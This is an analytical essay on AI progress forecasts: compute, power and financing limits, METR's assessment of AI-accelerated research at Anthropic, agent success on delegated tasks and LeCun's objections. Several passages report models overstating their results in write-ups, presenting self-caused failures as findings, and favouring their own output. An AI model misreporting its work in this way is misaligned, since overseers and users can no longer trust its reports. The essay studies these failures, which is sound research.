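Hardware growth has already slowed somewhat. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Using 2.5 instead of 3.75, the product of the table's first two rows, lowers the growth of effective compute to 7.5-fold a year. That is about a sixth slower on a logarithmic scale, but still far from a plateau.

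The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If that continues while chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's largest run will need 1.6 times the previous year's share of the world's new chips. At that rate, a share of 5% would grow to half within five years. Developers also want those chips for serving customers, so the largest runs will have to slow towards the growth rate of chip sales.

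### When power, money and text would run short

In the most thorough study of these limits, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably carry out a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. They expected electric power to be the tightest constraint, followed by chip manufacturing.

Newer figures on power are less encouraging. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (April 2026) puts their 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours, so AI would use roughly 390 terawatt-hours more in 2030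 than in 2025. But if chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will grow nearly a hundredfold in those five years. Even if the energy needed per calculation fell tenfold over that time, AI would need about ten times as much electricity. That would fit the IEA's projection only if AI used less than 45 terawatt-hours in 2025, under a tenth of the data-center total.

So either chip sales slow well before 2030, or the projection, which assumes governments' stated policies, is too low. The IEA blames slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support.

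Money may run short at about the same time. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend up to 1.8 times as much in 2026 as they did in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $4.3 trillion in 2029, around a seventh of the US economy. The Next Web reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that Alphabet and Meta already spend more cash than they take in. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters.

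Revenue could pay for some of this spending. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If revenue kept growing that fast, it would catch up with spending in a few years. If it grew only as fast as spending, it would remain too low to cover the spending, and investors would have to keep paying the difference.

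Text was the first input that people worried would run out. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032. If developers split added computing power evenly between parameters and data, four times the computing power requires twice as many tokens, so even a large stock runs out quickly. The shortage matters less now than it seemed to in 2024, because reinforcement learning lets models produce their own training data. Genewein and colleagues think this may solve the problem relatively smoothly. The method works best where a program can check the results.

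These estimates suggest that fast growth could continue for another two or three years but becomes doubtful from about 2030. If time horizons keep growing at the recent pace, they would reach a working year in mid-2028, before most of the limits apply. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in early 2030, when there may not be enough chips, power or money to sustain the trend.

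### What METR found at Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research could make up for slower growth in hardware. The best evidence that this is happening comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

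The calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

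*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) bases its case for a change of slope on Anthropic's unreleased internal models, since the public models alone would also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.6 or 1.7 times the old rate fits quite well. Epoch's public index shows no such break, and its record scores from September 2024 to September 2026 lie close to one line. The doubling may therefore be real at Anthropic but much weaker across the industry.

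METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. One may be hiring, which two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned, by dprkay's count. One of the two called it the biggest factor.

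*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This conclusion matters most for the extrapolation, but outsiders have almost nothing to judge it by. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

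The acceleration seems to be recent and growing. In April 2026, Anthropic put AI's effect on its overall progress "well short" of a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

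### How much faster do researchers work?

Another line of evidence comes from the researchers' own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, worked out what an eightfold increase would imply. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI doesn't help with the other half. A standard economic model of output from two inputs then raises the eightfold increase to the power of one half:

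$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

So each researcher gets 2.8 times as much done. But AI progress also takes computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that labour has a weight of about 0.55 and computing power one of 0.45. With the same number of chips, overall progress speeds up by

$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77.$$

That is very close to the 1.8 implied by METR's estimates. The agreement may be partly luck, because both weights are guesses and AI tends to write more lines of code than people do for the same job. If half of the extra code is padding, the estimate drops to about 1.5. Kwa's calculation is more useful for showing that research speeds up by less than researchers do. To double the overall pace with a fixed supply of chips, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

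Researchers' own estimates are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in March. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In an earlier METR trial, programmers believed that AI had sped them up by 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much.

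In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant the same job, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

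The two models came out only four months apart, so this is a large difference. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. But METR presents the experiment as a pilot, and it covers a single task in which the goal was to improve a number. It compares two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. It also counts only active human work, so saving 45% of those hours wouldn't necessarily finish a project 45% sooner if people spend much of the project waiting for results.

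### Research that agents cannot yet do alone

The results are much worse when people leave the research to AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and Epoch AI compared the improvement they achieved with that from the human method.

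GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one. Fable 5 did poorly here even though it gave researchers a clear advantage in METR's pilot. Evidently a model can greatly help a person who knows what to try and still come up with very little by itself.

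*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The agents were given the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days per question, $3,000 for the model, additional money for experiments and full use of the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

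Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The papers failed because the agents used poor judgment. They started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, badly designed experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

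Automated reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents added caveats when they needed to rethink the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible way forward, because developers could use an AI reviewer's verdicts for reinforcement learning if it can reliably recognise good research. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad or just reject everything.

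The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. However, the scores were so low that modestly more lenient graders would have reached the same verdict. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they are less likely to come from a quirk of one model or its software. Stronger models have come out since.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding. Human researchers at Anthropic choose the questions, and AI carries out more and more of the work. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. How much this holds back progress depends on what the work at a leading lab consists of. Today's agents can already do a lot of it if most of it is improving well-defined numbers, but not if it depends on ideas like the human method in Epoch's test. Kirgis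 and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work is of each kind, and the labs have not published this.

### Why a speed-up may not compound

If AI has doubled the pace of research and nothing else changes, the trend line becomes twice as steep but stays straight. It will keep getting steeper only if each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

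A simple model makes this precise. Let the first round of improvement take a time $T_0$. Each round multiplies the speed of research by $s$ and multiplies the work needed for the following round by $d$. After $n$ rounds, the next one takes

$$T_n = T_0 \left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^n.$$

If the first round takes 12 months, and each round doubles the speed of research but triples the work needed for the next, the next two rounds take 18 and 27 months. Progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more. If the work grows only 1.5 times per round, the next two rounds take 9 months and just under 7, and infinitely many rounds would fit into 48 months. This is the mathematical singularity behind some predictions of an intelligence explosion. In practice, frictions would bend the curve into an S-shape long before then, though nobody knows when. Cotra discusses short extrapolations that reach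 superintelligence within a year, and these assume that the acceleration compounds.

Past progress suggests that $d$ is well above 1. For years, developers have multiplied their computing power while Epoch's index has risen in roughly equal steps, so each step has taken more computing power than the one before. It is unclear whether $s$ is now larger than $d$, but the redacted evidence on bottlenecks might help answer that.

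Scarce computing power can also cancel a speed-up, because faster researchers think of more experiments than they can run. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself makes research about $3^{0.45}$, or 1.6, times as productive each year. If that growth stopped, AI would have to make researchers almost two and a half times as productive each year to make up for it. AI could do that on a task like the one in METR's pilot, where four months of better models brought a gain of 1.8 times, but there is no sign yet that it could on a task like Epoch's, where the models reached 15% and 2% of what people had achieved.

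## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

The evidence for fast progress comes mostly from checkable tasks, such as code with tests and formal proofs. Much paid work is open-ended, meaning that it takes judgment or a long wait to tell whether it went well. Examples include choosing a research direction and designing a chart that readers will understand. If models improve at such work about as fast as at code and mathematics, the trend lines are a fair guide to when AI will reach human level. If they improve much more slowly, METR's trend line could reach tasks that take a person a working year while people still had to do a large part of most jobs.

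### Why training and testing use the same tasks

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so it needs scoring that is quick and hard to game. Software tests can often score a program in seconds, whereas a new research direction may take a year to produce results, and experts may then disagree about them. Benchmarks also need quick, reliable scoring, so developers end up training models on the same kinds of task that benchmarks measure. Benchmark scores can therefore rise faster than general ability, even if no test questions have leaked and no model has cheated.

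When Epoch AI checked whether progress had sped up, the three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which the labs have deliberately targeted. A fourth, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed none. Epoch suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on WeirdML's setup, in which models work without external tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real acceleration. A program can mark WeirdML too, so if Epoch's explanation is right, the speed-up depends on what developers train on and not just on whether a task is easy to mark.

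Some carry-over is still likely, because open-ended projects contain many checkable steps, and habits such as testing one's own work or abandoning a failed approach are useful almost anywhere. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research papers, which agents could not have done a few years earlier. But the papers failed because the agents showed poor judgment, and once agents can do the checkable steps, more practice on those steps doesn't help much with the rest.

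Developers can also try to make open-ended work checkable by having people or another model grade it. Human grading is slow and expensive, and AI grading is only as good as the grading model's judgment. In both cases, the model being trained learns to produce work that gets high grades, which is a little different from learning to do good work.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) has the most detailed public data on how agents perform in real research. It covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to coding agents. For each task, OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed and whether the agent succeeded without human help. This measure of success is stricter than the one in OpenAI's September post, which included tasks where someone had stepped in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated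 Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

That is a large improvement in seven months, on work that somebody wanted done. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the figures don't isolate the agents' ability. Researchers may have stopped delegating tasks that agents do badly, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had stayed the same. Or they may have started delegating harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Grouping tasks by length helps only a little, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clearly anyone can specify them.

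The success rate also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Longer serving tasks could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. At the rate success fell with length in October, the serving tasks would have to be about forty times as long as the monitoring tasks to account for all of it.

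Serving code ranks at the bottom, which is odd because it is software, and programs can test much of it. Spotting trouble in a training run seems to require more judgment, yet it ranks higher. The divide between checkable and open-ended tasks is evidently too crude to predict success on its own. One possible reason is that serving code must fit into a large existing system whose requirements nobody has fully written down, but OpenAI's percentages aren't enough to confirm that.

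OpenAI also interviewed its researchers, who criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. OpenAI has a commercial interest in Codex, and an insight that an agent "helped generate" could owe a great deal to the person using it. Even so, this is an example of an agent contributing to the open-ended part of research, and it comes from AI research, where such contributions would matter most.

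The same report includes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer is consistent with how much the researchers used their agents. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. These agents failed, or needed help, on more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So people can find an agent very valuable well before it can work alone, and heavy use is not good evidence that its judgment has improved.

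### Work that has to meet an employee's standard

OpenAI's figures have no human comparison, because nobody knows how often a colleague would have completed the same requests without a follow-up question. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) does include one. It tests models on Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Staff grade the output against the requirements that a human's work would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

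In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it, and the requirements that the models missed may well be the hard ones. For instance, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could run.

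GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The work required no difficult mathematics or code, and a careful junior researcher would have wondered why so many answers were missing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph too cluttered to read easily.

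Newer models also fell short of the employee standard on every task in Hong's November test. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index therefore didn't reflect a large difference between the two best models on this kind of work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the main findings.

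The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a problem for any plan to train judgment with AI graders, because a grader with this bias would reward the faults the training is supposed to remove.

The test also has a bias that makes AI look worse over time. Hong and colleagues have removed one task so far, a basic charting task, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that models can do, the average score could stay near 65% for years while the amount of work left to people shrinks. The number of tasks removed each year would then be a better measure of progress than the score.

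### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks requiring judgment to METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." Newsroom America, summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, gives both ratings but also reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The ratings are the better guide because they are in METR's own words. The two accounts may be compatible, since a design can be just good enough to pass and still not be worth running.

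In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy has no proof checker, so a test like this has to compare the model's scores with people's ratings. METR had used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments before, for example to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of its September release (METR, 2026).

METR's other evaluations in 2026 show the same split between checkable and open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR (2026) later added Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, to its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) called the next version, Mythos 5.2,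 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because it did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, but METR approved the final text.

So judgment has improved on at least one task over the past year, from clearly inadequate to just about adequate. The verbal ratings don't show how fast it improved, because a phrase like "borderline above the bar" can't be converted into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

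### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to quantify the gap. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI (Google's in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon) to estimate the agents' horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. He then used the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict their horizons on METR's tasks. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the one estimated from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

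The 33-fold ratio is much more credible than Naam's larger ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the companies' internal horizons with those of the best models available on 1 September. His conversion gives those models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7-hour figure is hard to believe, because METR's November estimate of the best models' 50% horizon is near 40 hours, and GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 18% of its 50% horizon. The same proportion of 40 hours is about seven hours, close to the expected horizon of about six and a half hours implied by the 33-fold ratio.

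A 33-fold gap is also less strange than it sounds. METR's human times come from people who had never seen the project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume that knowledge, the same work counts as a shorter task at OpenAI than at METR. METR also gives complete instructions, while a researcher may type two hurried sentences and expect to clarify them later. The gap also looks larger at an 80% success rate than it would at 50%, for a reason related to impossible tasks.

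Naam lists three objections to his comparison: the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some real tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index probably matters little. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores two points lower in software engineering than on the general index, and software engineering is closer to what OpenAI's researchers use agents for. The index has been rising by about 14 points in the time METR's horizon takes to grow tenfold, so two points correspond to a factor of about 1.4 in the horizon. Using the software score would cut a 33-fold gap to about 24-fold.

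The conversion into hours is a bigger weakness, because both internal horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes. If the same is true of real tasks, a 30-minute task is almost no harder than a 12-minute one, and leaving out the range between them reduces the gap to about 13-fold. The possible errors in METR's human times that ErnestScribbler examined also add uncertainty.

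If Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, that cannot explain the 33-fold gap, because the figure compares horizons for matched models. But it could mean that the best agents in real use are better than OpenAI's. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% six months later, according to The Rundown AI. Here "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure can't be converted into a horizon. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls its redactions in the METR assessment irresponsible. He has a point, because without that data outsiders can't test the claim that Anthropic is ahead.

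The most serious objection is that some tasks are impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug in another team's system or an improvement from an idea that doesn't work. If a fifth of all requests were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. A slightly imperfect one would fall below 80% at every task length, so it would have no 80% horizon. METR's suite has much less of this problem, because people have completed most of its tasks.

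### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Whether the gap is widening matters more than its size, and OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. This involves treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and drawing the type of success curve METR uses through the two points for each month.

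| Horizon on tasks delegated at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% success, if a fifth of tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, so his estimate of the level seems reasonable. But the growth rate depends on the success threshold. The same percentages give a doubling time of 5 months at 50% success and 19 months at 80%. The 80% horizon grew more slowly because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve, as can also happen in METR's data.

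The last row excludes the impossible fifth of requests and measures success only on those an agent could have completed. The 80% horizon then doubles every six months, about three times as fast as when all requests are counted. The slow growth that worries Naam could therefore be mostly the result of impossible requests limiting the success rate. However, no published figure shows how many of OpenAI's requests were impossible. A fifth may be too many, and if none were impossible, the growth at 80% really is slow.

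Each month has only two data points, which cover a range of two to eight hours. The 80% horizons lie far outside that range, so they are much less reliable than the 50% horizons, which fall inside it in October and not very far below it in March. Measured by the 50% horizon, delegated work at OpenAI improved more slowly than METR's 3.6-month doubling but faster than the seven-month doubling that METR first reported in 2025. Each doubling on METR's tasks came with about 0.7 of a doubling on real work. If researchers also became better at choosing what to delegate, the true carry-over was lower.

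Even this evidence is only about carry-over to research engineering, most of which is closer to METR's tasks than management or design is. In OpenAI's September count, agents still did little high-level planning, and the success rates exclude work that researchers never delegate.

### What a constant gap and a widening gap would mean

If the gap stays the same size, it delays every milestone by a fixed amount. A 33-fold gap is $\log_2 33 \approx 5$ doublings, which take about 18 months at 3.6 months each. METR's trend line reaches tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2028, so AI would reach the same length on real work in early 2030. That is a modest delay for someone who expected human-level AI in 2028, though shortages of chips and power may have slowed the trend by then.

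A widening gap means that the trend on real work has a different slope. If the horizon on benchmarks doubles every $d_b$ months and the horizon on real work every $d_r$ months, a gap that starts at $G_0$ grows after $t$ months to

$$G(t) = G_0 \cdot 2^{\,t\,(1/d_b - 1/d_r)}.$$

The gap stays constant when the two doubling times are equal, because the exponent is then zero. The table is based on a starting gap of 33-fold in November 2026, when METR's 50% horizon was about 40 hours, and on METR's horizon continuing to double every 3.6 months. It uses Naam's ratio for 50% success, although he calculated it for 80%.

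| Doubling time on real work | Gap in November 2027 | Gap in November 2028 | Real work reaches a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | 33-fold | early 2030 |
| 5 months | 63-fold | 120-fold | spring 2031 |
| 19 months | about 215-fold | about 1,400-fold | 2043 |

The starting gap has little influence on these dates, and the slope matters far more. OpenAI's October figure of 2.2 hours suggests a gap of less than 20-fold at 50% success, which would bring each date forward by slightly less than one doubling time. If the time horizon on real work doubles every five months, it reaches a work year about fifteen months later than it would with a constant gap. If it doubles every 19 months, it takes nearly fourteen years longer, and no one can sensibly extrapolate computing power and investment that far.

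The evidence fits the five-month row best. If that is right, the benchmarks overstate the pace of progress on delegated work, but that progress is still rapid, since doubling every five months means about fivefold growth each year. A doubling time of 19 months would weaken the extrapolation much more, because the fastest-rising charts would then be of little use for predicting how soon AI could take over the work itself. OpenAI's data don't rule out a 19-month doubling time for work that has to be highly reliable.

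### Which data would settle it

OpenAI could answer much of this question with records it already has. It could save a fixed sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March, including the files and instructions the agent received, and run each new model on it. Because the tasks would stay the same, any rise in success would have to come from the agents. Errors in the estimated human times would also matter less, since they would be the same for every model. The sample would have to be kept out of later training data, or the models might learn the answers.

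A second experiment would give a random sample of the same requests to human colleagues. Their failures would show roughly how many requests are impossible or too vague, and the time they took would replace OpenAI's estimates. Their success rate would also provide a baseline for agents. If people complete only 85% of the requests, an agent that completes 80% has nearly matched them.

Companies could also publish success rates for each task length and kind of work, as OpenAI has begun to do, instead of a single time horizon. If the gap is constant, the whole curve of success against task length should shift towards longer tasks at the pace of METR's trend. If the gap is widening because agents lack judgment, success should keep rising on work such as monitoring but stay low on design and planning. If a fraction of the tasks is impossible, success should level off at the same ceiling even on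 very short tasks.

A year of such data would easily distinguish a doubling time of 19 months from one of 3.6 months, because the gaps would differ by a factor of more than six. Distinguishing 5 months from 3.6 would take longer, perhaps two years. The difference after one year would be less than twofold, and changes in METR's tasks have shifted individual models' horizons by about that much.

Even a frozen sample is of limited use for judging the most open-ended work. If it takes a year to find out whether a research plan was good, several newer models will have replaced the one that wrote it by then.

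## Why does LeCun reject the extrapolation?

Yann LeCun doesn't expect better training to close the gap between checkable and open-ended work, because he thinks language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching human-level AI. He won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years. He left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models.

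### What he grants and what he denies

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that there is plainly a market for them, but answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether they will lead to human-level intelligence. At the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in September 2026, he granted that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins mathematical olympiads, according to *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a transcript by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. In April, he had called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human level "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

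LeCun attributes the recent gains to the fields where they occurred, code and mathematics. He told Gamble that in these fields, manipulating symbols is more or less the same as reasoning. He also thinks next-word prediction does well there because the sequences are predictable, unlike most of the real world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report on his October visit to Seoul.

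A sentence is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Data from a camera or a factory sensor is continuous (each number can take any value in a range), high-dimensional (it has a great many numbers at once) and noisy (much of the variation is random). LeCun said in Paris in July that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals like these (quoted in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*).

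LeCun therefore disputes the fourth condition of the extrapolation, that the measured abilities cover what human-level AI requires. Because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, he can accept every data point on its chart and still reject the conclusion.

But LeCun's concession on mathematics is larger than he suggests. He also told Gamble that language models accumulate and retrieve declarative knowledge (facts that can be stated), whereas intelligence means solving new problems without having trained for them. The proofs in OpenAI's October manuscripts were new, so the models could not have retrieved them. At least in mathematics, then, language models now do some of what he counts as intelligence.

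### Do errors compound?

In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong if it writes for long enough. Suppose every token has the same probability $e$ of being a mistake that ruins the answer, whatever came before it. An answer of $n$ tokens is then right with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If one token in a thousand is a mistake, a 1,000-token answer will be correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Agents now write far more than 10,000 tokens on a single task, so at that error rate they would almost never finish one.

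The formula assumes that every token is equally risky and that no mistake can be corrected. Most tokens carry little risk, because it rarely matters whether a model writes "big" or "large", and only a few decisions are dangerous. Models can also often correct their mistakes. Reasoning models check their work, and coding agents run their programs and read the error messages. If a model corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes, the probability becomes $(1-e(1-c))^n$. The table keeps $e$ at one in a thousand.

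| Share of mistakes repaired | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.0045% | practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the output, as LeCun says. But each tenfold cut in the rate of unrepaired mistakes lets a model write ten times as much at the same reliability, and his argument sets no limit on how many such cuts developers can make. In Ord's half-life model of time horizons, the chance of success also falls exponentially with task length, and the horizon has grown from minutes to about a work week.

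The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. If errors in different lines were independent, an even chance of getting every line right would require an error rate below about one in 25 million lines. Claude didn't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

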